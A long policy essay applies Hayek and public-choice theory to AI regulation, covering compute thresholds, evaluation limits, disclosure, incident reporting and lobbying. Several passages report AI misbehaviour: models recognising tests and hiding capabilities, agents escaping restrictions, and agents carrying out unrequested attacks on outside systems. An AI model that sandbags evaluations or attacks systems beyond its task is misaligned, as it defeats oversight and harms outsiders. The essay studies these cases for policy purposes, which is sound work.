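Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, the few people who know why bid up its price, and everyone else uses less.

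Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. Whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus is much more like a scientific question than a question of local knowledge, such as which ships are sailing half-empty.

### Is the obstacle computation or discovery?

Lange and many later writers took Hayek to mean that no authority could collect and process the facts quickly enough. Lange eventually called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and thought a computer could solve the market's equations in under half a second. If the obstacle is collecting and processing facts quickly enough, each improvement in computers weakens Hayek's argument.

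Hayek's later work makes this reading harder to defend. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. People's most useful knowledge is often an ability to notice opportunities, which they couldn't report to a government agency in advance.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because they could now see and try it. A planner with all of Sony's survey data would have cancelled the project.

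The lecture also supports Lange's reading a little. Hayek granted that an economy could produce more if one computer held all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire, but he knew of no way to get it there. He also admitted that nobody can test how well competition finds unknown facts, because the tester would have to know the facts already, which makes his theory difficult to prove or refute.

### How AI could favour central control

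In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens the case for dispersed control because it turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy and lets the headquarters process much more of that data.

Their model is about a company. Suppose a headquarters works with two café managers, who each decide how much effort to put into learning what local customers like. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so a manager's incentive depends partly on what she could earn if she fell out with headquarters. She could carry on alone only if she, rather than headquarters, owned her café.

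Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. The first, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that a manager could realise without headquarters. The second, λ, is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. The model divides profits according to each party's average contribution over every order in which they could join the business. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is proportional to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café and λ/6 if headquarters does. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

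λ > 1 + 3α

It always strengthens headquarters' own incentive, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make effort at least 60% more valuable.

This assumes that headquarters can get the managers' knowledge. If it can't, owning the second café doesn't help it work with the first manager, and the managers should own their cafés, as Hayek would have expected. AI changes the answer if it can learn what the managers know from sales records and recorded conversations.

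Headquarters also has limited attention. With N cafés, of which it can properly process only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must be above 6 if headquarters can process 20 cafés, but only above 1.5 if AI lets it process 80.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this in American retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its managers when to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Most of that growth came before modern AI, so it shows that information technology may favour large firms, but it doesn't show how much further AI will concentrate the market.

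### The replies

AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that a café chain's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains. A café owner with good AI might not need headquarters. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, explains why planning inside a firm is easier than planning an economy. Walmart can tell whether a warehouse is worth its cost because other companies buy land, trucks and labour at market prices. If one organisation owned everything, it would have no outside prices to check its plans against. This argument is better than Davidson's claim, based on the models of 2023, that AI can't go beyond its training data.

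The Cosmos Institute essay objects that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain how AI could move knowledge but not how it could replace the process that creates it. The essay adds that someone has to decide what to record. A bank might store the transcript of a loan meeting but not the handshake, and then train its AI only on the transcript. cpwalker, in *Context Engineering*, similarly thinks the hard part is deciding what the AI needs to know. At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. It argues that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence runs into the same problem as central planning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in DBx (2026).

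These replies are strong arguments against a fully planned economy, but a reader of the Cosmos Institute essay pointed out that society could still become far more centralised than it is today. That is closer to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict, and the replies don't rule it out.

### Why safety rules need less knowledge

A ministry that rationed chips would have to compare everyone's need for them, which is the problem Hayek described. A safety rule requires less knowledge. Officials can require developers to block internet access during hacking tests without knowing what AI should become, as long as they know that agents sometimes escape. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with competition.

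Safety rules still require some knowledge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* applies the knowledge problem to regulation itself. Regulators can't be sure whether a rule will work, so they rely on rules of thumb, which often lead them to regulate too much or too little. Fire codes are based on many thousands of fires, whereas frontier AI has had few serious accidents. Much of its danger is therefore what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the odds. AEI's *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors and What Should They Watch* uses Knight's distinction to argue that regulating AI requires judgement as well as measurement.

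Local knowledge matters inside a laboratory too. The engineer who maintains a monitoring system may know which alerts her colleagues ignore, but no official in Washington will. This is a good reason for regulators not to dictate in detail how developers build monitors, but it doesn't justify letting developers go without monitors.

Acemoglu (2023) uses Hayek's argument to criticise unregulated markets. He worries that much of humanity could come to get its information from a few companies' models, so defenders of decentralisation may need regulation to preserve it. He also warns that a planner who knew everything could still do terrible things. Stalin, for example, had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to take the grain. Acemoglu's argument supports breaking up concentrated power more than it supports safety testing, and it applies to governments as well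 as companies.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is also only indirectly relevant to safety rules. AI could help an agency read millions of records from a developer, but the agency would need to obtain them first. Developers already have the records and the best models, so AI may increase their advantage over regulators.

### How compute thresholds entered the law

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. These thresholds are a good test of what regulators can know, because regulators can measure compute fairly well but want to measure danger, which is harder.

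President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

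President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that used this threshold, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a transparency law with the same threshold and extra duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

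Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. These thresholds are round numbers near the size of the largest training runs of the time. Their main advantages are that a developer can calculate its compute before training starts and that they exempt universities and small companies.

### Why a fixed line drifts

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations could do something dangerous. The table shows how much compute another developer would need to reach the same capability two years later.

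| Improvement in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Above the EU's line of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times a year | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | Barely |
| 5.3 times a year | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 6 times a year | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |

The commonly cited estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 times a year (halving every 14 months) to 5.3 (every five months). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025) used a different method and got a higher estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain depends on scale, so small models have improved less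 than the average suggests. A regulator who wanted to adjust a compute threshold to track one dangerous capability would, after two years, have to choose among values that differ by a factor of ten.

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13)). It beat the original GPT-4 on many tests with less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. V3 was well below the EU's compute threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded.

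If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow from 10^26 operations per run to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while missing smaller ones with capabilities that once caused widespread alarm.

Moving the threshold can't solve both problems. To keep covering models with a fixed level of dangerous capability, regulators would have to lower it. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 4 × 10^23 after five years, which costs about $340,000 in chip time at $2.35 an hour. A threshold that low would cover a great many developers. To keep pace with the frontier, regulators would have to raise the threshold, as Belfield expects, and leave earlier frontier models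 unsupervised. They would face the same choice in setting a cap on training permits.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that regulators use them only to decide which models to examine first. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, a developer can argue that its model above the threshold is not, and the Commission can change the threshold. All three require knowing more about a model than how much compute was used to train it.

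Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. This makes sense for companies that train many models and use some only internally, and a company's size doesn't change whenever someone improves a training method. But it would miss a small company with one dangerous model. If the tests were good enough, a law could cover both large developers and any model that failed a serious test.

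### Why tests leave everyone uncertain

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In early 2026 METR's figures were about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

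The difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Suppose a test has only five tasks that take a person more than 16 hours, and a model completes four of them. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. A better model that completed all five would look only slightly better. Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, because people have to do them too. If three experts, paid $100 an hour, each attempted 50 month-long tasks (160 hours each), their pay alone would come to $2.4 million. By the time they finished, a new model might be able to complete nearly all of the new tasks.

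Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will change its behaviour, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Testers can run that check only if they are able to alter the model's inner workings.

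Regulators can learn much less from a safety test if models recognise it and hide what they can do. Suppose one model in 20 has a dangerous capability, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before the test. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught hide their capability, that chance is 3.4%.

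Official institutes, private evaluators and developers all have these problems, though some have better access than others. Replacing one kind of tester with another won't remove the uncertainty. Having several may still help, because a mistake in one test is less likely to appear in all of them.

### What buyers and investors don't know

People who use Hayek's argument against regulators often assume that market prices reflect more knowledge of AI's dangers than regulators have. In his tin example, some traders know about the shortage and profit by acting on it, which moves the price. An engineer who finds a flaw in her company's monitoring system usually can't trade on what she knows. Her employer may have no publicly traded shares, and if it does, trading on the secret would probably be illegal. She may also have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

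Customers can see whether a company's model writes good software, and investors can see how much revenue it brings in, but neither can see failed safety tests unless the company shows them. Insurers can ask more questions, but they also depend on what the company tells them. Competition reveals what customers will pay for, because they find out quickly whether they like a product, but it is much worse at revealing dangers that haven't yet hurt anybody.

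The economist Roland Fryer, as quoted by aritang, in *WSJ Opinion*, notes that companies, too, are sometimes still learning how their own systems work. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If nobody has measured a risk, a price can reflect people's guesses about it but can't show whether they are right. Fryer advises designing regulation to reveal information, instead of writing rules as though officials already had it.

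### Disclosure

The simplest way to do that is to make developers publish what they know. Some economists would say this can happen in a market without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that companies may disclose everything voluntarily. Suppose buyers know that every developer has measured its risk and can prove the result. The safest developer publishes. Buyers then assume the others are riskier than average, so the next safest publishes too, and so on until only the most dangerous developer is silent and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the most dangerous.

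Voluntary disclosure fails when buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result, which is often the case in AI. A legal duty to publish avoids that problem but can create another. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) shows that companies may investigate less if they must disclose whatever they find. The obvious remedy is to require certain tests as well as publication of the results. Regulators then have to know which tests are worth running, but that takes far less knowledge than designing a model.

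Disclosure also helps people outside government, since buyers, investors and rival scientists can use published results. Some details would help an attacker, so developers should give those only to regulators or trusted testers.

### Incident reports

An accident report can reveal a danger no one thought to test for. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* considers the EU's reporting duty particularly valuable for this reason. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours.

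Reports of near misses are especially important because a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If 300 frontier training runs end without a catastrophe, the true chance could still be as high as 1% per run, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of seeing no catastrophes. But if an agent escaped its restrictions in ten of those runs, regulators could study the escapes.

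Companies have reasons to keep near misses quiet. American aviation reduces this problem with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could protect engineers who report incidents. Victims and cloud companies should be able to report too, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

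### Resident inspectors

Hayek thought decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts. A government can apply this insight by placing its own staff on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants and normally moves them after no more than seven years, so that they don't become too close to plant employees.

Resident inspectors at an AI laboratory could learn which alerts engineers ignore and which results never reach the written report. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept, they would have a legal right to stay after finding something embarrassing. They would also cost much more than paper disclosures. At $250,000 each, eight inspectors at each of five developers would cost $10 million a year, equal to the entire budget of the American testing centre. Developers would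 probably also want to hire the inspectors who understand frontier models.

### Rules about outcomes

Regulators do not need to know how a laboratory works if they set only the result they want. For example, a rule that no test agent may enter an outsider's computer lets engineers choose how to comply and switch to a better method when they find one. Investigators can usually establish whether someone broke the rule, at least once the victim notices the intrusion.

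Rules like this are much less useful for rare catastrophes. Regulators have no incidents to count, so they must judge precautions and tests, as they would in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. The most useful thing regulators can do early on is improve their own information.

What regulators know also affects how long they should wait before writing stricter rules. In comments on federal policy, ICLE stresses the option value of information, which is the benefit of delaying a decision until you know more. Suppose a rule would bring a net benefit of $10 billion if a danger is real and a net loss of $4 billion if it isn't, and the chance that it is real is 30%. Adopting the rule now is worth $0.2 billion on average. If officials can learn the truth within a year, and a real danger would do $2 billion of damage in the meantime, waiting is worth $2.4 billion on average. But if they learn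 nothing in that year and then adopt the rule, the average result is a loss of $0.4 billion.

Waiting is therefore a good policy only if the government uses the time to learn, as Winter and Bullock recommend, and the damage in the meantime is limited. ICLE also wants AI rules to expire unless legislators renew them. This would suit compute thresholds, which go out of date quickly, but a useful disclosure law could lapse just because a divided legislature failed to vote. Legislators could avoid that by keeping the duty to disclose in place and setting an expiry date only for the compute threshold that triggers it.

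## Which regime is easiest for interest groups to capture?

An agency that knows a great deal about AI may still favour whoever lobbies it best. Critics of licensing say the biggest developers will write the licence conditions, while critics of minimal intervention say the same developers have already persuaded legislators to leave them alone. Both accusations draw on an older theory about which groups manage to organise and what they ask for.

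### Why five firms can beat 100 million people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. Small groups have less trouble, because each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying for a whole campaign, and the others notice if one member does nothing.

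Suppose a rule would bring five firms $200 million each and cost 100 million people $20 each. The public would lose $2 billion, twice what the firms would gain. But if one firm could raise the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points, it would profit from any campaign costing less than $20 million, even if the other four did nothing. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon reading a draft rule to save $20. If one person in a thousand gave the full $20 to fight it, the opposition would have $2 million.

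In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought established firms especially valued the power to keep competitors out. For example, he cited the American agency that licensed airlines, which had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

The theory has trouble explaining laws that impose heavy costs on an industry for the benefit of a scattered public, such as the clean air laws of the 1970s. Sometimes a scandal or a determined campaigner gets the public's attention. But the theory does explain why this is unusual and why the attention often fades before officials write the detailed rules.

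Bruce Yandle added that commercial lobbies do best when they have moral allies. His example is a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists want the ban for religious reasons, and bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to meet, and a politician can please both while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

### Do large developers want regulation?

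Yandle applies this idea to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. Microsoft and Google soon endorsed regulation too. Yandle accepts that Altman may have been sincere about the danger, but points out that OpenAI would have helped set the standards for everyone who came later.

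An essay from the R Street Institute explains how safety rules could protect established developers. Much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small companies. If an audit and its paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. Established companies also already have lobbyists, while companies that don't exist yet can't lobby. The essay adds that established companies have a motive, since competition had cut the price of AI models by about 80% since 2023, after adjusting for quality.

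A legislator can remove much of this advantage by exempting small companies, as California did when it applied some duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a rule may even help newcomers. It would still hurt a company about to cross the revenue threshold, so the exemption has to end gradually.

The opposite worry is that large developers will use their influence to prevent regulation. If a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each, Olson's argument implies that the firms will defeat it. The public would gain twice what the firms lost, but would again have little reason to organise.

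The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of the technology industry, thinks this happened in California in the dispute over SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It says Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in 15 months. Large parts of the industry fought the bill, although it covered only the most expensive models. Anthropic first opposed it but, after amendments, said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was "not certain of this".

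OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of Yandle's argument, because the bill would have made OpenAI one of the few companies with their own regulator. It is weaker evidence against a more careful version, because a developer may want a federal licence that it helps to design and still oppose a state law that somebody else wrote.

### The groups that AI threatens

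Dean Ball, who proposed the certification plan described earlier, worries less about capture by AI developers than by teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. He says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. A central AI regulator would give those other groups one place to apply pressure.

Ball described how this might happen in his newsletter while California was considering SB 1047. His argument, in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, runs roughly as follows:

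1. A state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models.
2. Few catastrophes occur, and police and other agencies deal with those that do. The new agency's staff need some way to prove their value.
3. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions, which are powerful in California, complain to legislators.
4. The same general-purpose models do the teaching, so legislators ask the agency whether the models are biased or follow the curriculum.
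5. The agency has no authority over education, but it can look again at the developer's safety paperwork and decide that its assurances are not "reasonable" after all.
6. Legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

The argument depends most on the fifth step, which requires a legal standard vague enough for officials to use against a developer for some other reason. A law that let the agency act only on specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and allowed court appeals would make this step much harder. But rules about future AI tend to be vague because nobody knows exactly what the models will do. Ball's argument becomes stronger as legislators give an agency more discretion to cope with surprises.

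Teachers' unions can also lobby a legislature directly, whether or not an AI agency exists. One reader of Ball's essay feared that if a scandal broke in a state with no agency, politicians would panic and pass broader and worse rules. Ball's remedy would also leave no official with the power to stop a dangerous model.

Some of the groups Ball has in mind are active. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) found that the recording industry's association, which spent $1.5 million on federal lobbying in one quarter, had raised the use of AI in creative work. AARP, which represents older Americans, had raised age discrimination by AI hiring tools. A Financial Times count, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), found more than 500 organisations lobbying Washington on AI by the first half of 2025. These figures make Ball's prediction plausible, but musicians,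 for example, may have a good complaint about AI, and lobbying a legislature about it isn't in itself capture.

### Who set the safety institutes' standards?

AI Now says industry has already shaped the public bodies that test AI. It argues that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set or helped set many of the standards at the British and American safety institutes. It also thinks concern about existential risk brought governments and companies closer, while drawing attention away from harms such as discrimination.

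The institutes did cooperate closely with industry, since they could hardly have tested models otherwise. AI Now's evidence is mainly announcements of partnerships and testing agreements, which show that companies had an opportunity to influence the standards. Showing that they used it would require finding a test that became easier or a result that officials suppressed. Britain's institute has since published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, including that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulation. The American centre's silence is more suspicious, though the White House may be as responsible for it as the developers.

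### What policy experts told interviewers

The most detailed early evidence on regulatory capture in AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with people, mostly in the United States, who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

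| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as framing regulation as a loss to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, mainly through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of how a model works | 9 |
| The social or technical status of company leaders | 7 |
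| Influence over the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest because of industry influence. By that standard, most of the experts they interviewed thought the United States had not yet suffered capture. The experts mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and in one of these an economist said such barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

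The interviews are useful evidence of what well-informed people feared, but weak evidence of how much influence companies had. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random or interview anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. At the time, the United States had few AI rules to capture, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

They worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would set the agenda for legislation, and that prediction has held up well. The Illinois audits, for example, check developers against frameworks the developers write themselves, though legislators may have chosen this approach simply because it was practical.

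Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked at whether companies might overwhelm officials with technical evidence nobody else can match. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many.

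Businesses do not seem to overwhelm agencies with evidence in this forum, although trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses. Companies may not need to submit more evidence, because they can also make their case in private meetings, where no one counts the sources they cite. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

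Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much gloomier conclusion in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of global AI events for known methods of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are useful for finding examples but don't reliably show how common they are, because journalists rarely write about lobbyists whom officials ignored.

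### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

AI companies now lobby much more in Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). All three figures were company records, and they total $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported $7.5 million because the companies use different legal definitions of lobbying, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

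These lobbying budgets are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's would rent 20,000 H100s for less than two days. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) notes that older technology companies spend as much or more, with Google regularly above $3 million a quarter.

The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes. The article adds that spending doesn't prove a company got what it wanted. OpenAI, for example, lobbied on antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Safety advocates have good reason to want that protection, because developers could warn one another about dangerous flaws, but a cartel would want it too. This protection is the closest parallel in the filings to Yandle's Sunday ban, and its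 details would decide which group gained more.

Much more money went into the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), generally opposes AI regulation. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, more than $63 million.

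The fiercest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. The investigation also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

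Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that its money was more effective. Donors often back likely winners to have friends in office. Two state legislators behind major AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

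In 2026 AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation, whereas Stigler imagined an industry that wanted one thing. Anthropic may expect stricter rules to hurt its competitors more than itself, a motive Yandle would probably look for. But two-thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, so the public was also paying far more attention than Olson's theory would predict. The theory may fit better in 2027, when Congress and the agencies turn to details that few voters follow.

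### When does support for a law suggest capture?

A company may support a rule because it already complies and wants competitors to bear the same cost, because it prefers one federal law to 50 state laws, or because it agrees that the danger is real. A careful developer would support a good safety rule for the first and third reasons, and the public would benefit. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter therefore argues that an investigator who claims capture has to show both that the rule matches a group's wishes and that the group moved it away from the public interest.

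California's two audit laws show how hard it is to detect capture. A developer could sensibly support both, because SB 813 doesn't require it to hire an auditor, an audit may help it in court, and AB 1405's register would help it avoid incompetent auditors. But competent auditors also benefit the public, so a developer's letter of support would be almost no evidence of capture. The history of a bill is better evidence. AI Now attacked the 2025 text of SB 813 for letting companies use a safety certificate as a legal shield. The legislature later removed the shield, the opposite of what we would expect if developers had captured the process. The change to AB 1405 that let auditors take jobs with former clients sooner is more suspicious, though an investigator would still need to find out who asked for it and why.

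Official replies to lobbyists can be misleading too. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a powerful group's comment only to protect themselves in court when they reject it.

### What each regime offers to lobbyists

| What a group could capture | Who would want it | What they would ask for |
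|---|---|---|
| A legislature's decision not to act | Developers and investors | No new law, or a federal law that blocks state ones |
| A permit allocation | Established developers | Free permits based on past use, or a lower risk score |
| An audit market | Any developer with a weak safety record | A lenient auditor |
| A licensing agency | Established developers, threatened professions, politicians | Costly conditions for newcomers, or delays for unwelcome products |
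| A state-owned laboratory | Ministers, the armed forces, contractors, its own staff | Control of projects, contracts and jobs |

Inaction is probably the easiest regime for an interest group to obtain. An American bill has to get through committees and both houses and usually needs the president's signature, so a group that wants a new law has to win at every stage. If a lobby has a one-in-four chance of stopping a bill at each of four stages, it will stop the bill 68% of the time (1 − 0.75^4). Companies can capture the decision not to create an agency, even though supporters of minimal intervention are right that nobody can capture an agency that doesn't exist. This kind of capture is hard to prove because the result looks the same as honest caution.

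An audit market in which developers choose their auditors comes next. A developer doesn't need to lobby an auditor, because it can hire a different one. R Street argues that competition among private overseers reduces capture, since an overseer that gives false assurances loses credibility and then customers. This works for customers who can tell when an assurance is false. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private oversight, but before 2008 many of their customers could not tell when a rating was wrong.

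Interest groups have a reason to lobby for free permits because permits are worth money. If each of the 12 permits in the earlier example is worth $20 million, giving them all to existing developers is a gift of $240 million. An auction avoids a fight over who receives that gift. Lobbying over who gets the permits may also do less damage than it seems, as long as it doesn't increase the total number. When Congress divided up America's sulphur dioxide permits in 1990, it wrote many special provisions for particular electricity companies, but scaled back most allocations to limit the total. The risk multiplier is a more serious weakness, because few outsiders would notice a lenient score.

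A licensing agency is harder to capture quietly than an auditor, because it makes fewer and larger decisions and losing applicants can complain. But a captured agency can do more damage, because it can shut a competitor out altogether.

A state-owned laboratory would probably be the hardest for a company to capture, although contractors can capture one. In 2010 Congress told NASA to build a new rocket using existing shuttle contracts where practicable, which protected jobs in particular districts. The larger danger is that the government's own leaders will take over the laboratory for political or military ends, with no private rival to expose what they are hiding. A government that only holds shares in developers has a milder version of this problem, since it profits from lenient rules.

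In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), AI Now's Amba Kak says AI companies have worked as hard for an industrial policy that supports them as for weak regulation. Companies can therefore capture public computing programmes and data centre subsidies even in a country with no safety rules.

### Which safeguards would help

Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but it would not change who writes the standard. It also works badly if every auditor hopes for a job at one of the five companies they might audit.

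A levy can make developers fund evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. Suppose public testing costs $80 million a year and developers pay in proportion to their computing power. A developer with 40% of the total pays $32 million whatever the testers find. The formula should be in the statute, because a legislature that sets the testing budget every year can cut it to punish the testers for an awkward report.

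The levy fails if developers can choose who receives it. Before the financial crisis, American banks could change their federal regulator by changing their type of charter, and their fees then went to the new regulator. Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

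Publishing decisions, with reasons and a record of meetings, makes favours easier to spot. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. Olson's argument explains why. Somebody has to read the documents, and each member of the public would rather leave that to someone else. A government can pay a public advocate to read them. It can also publish who asked for a change to a standard, even if test questions stay secret.

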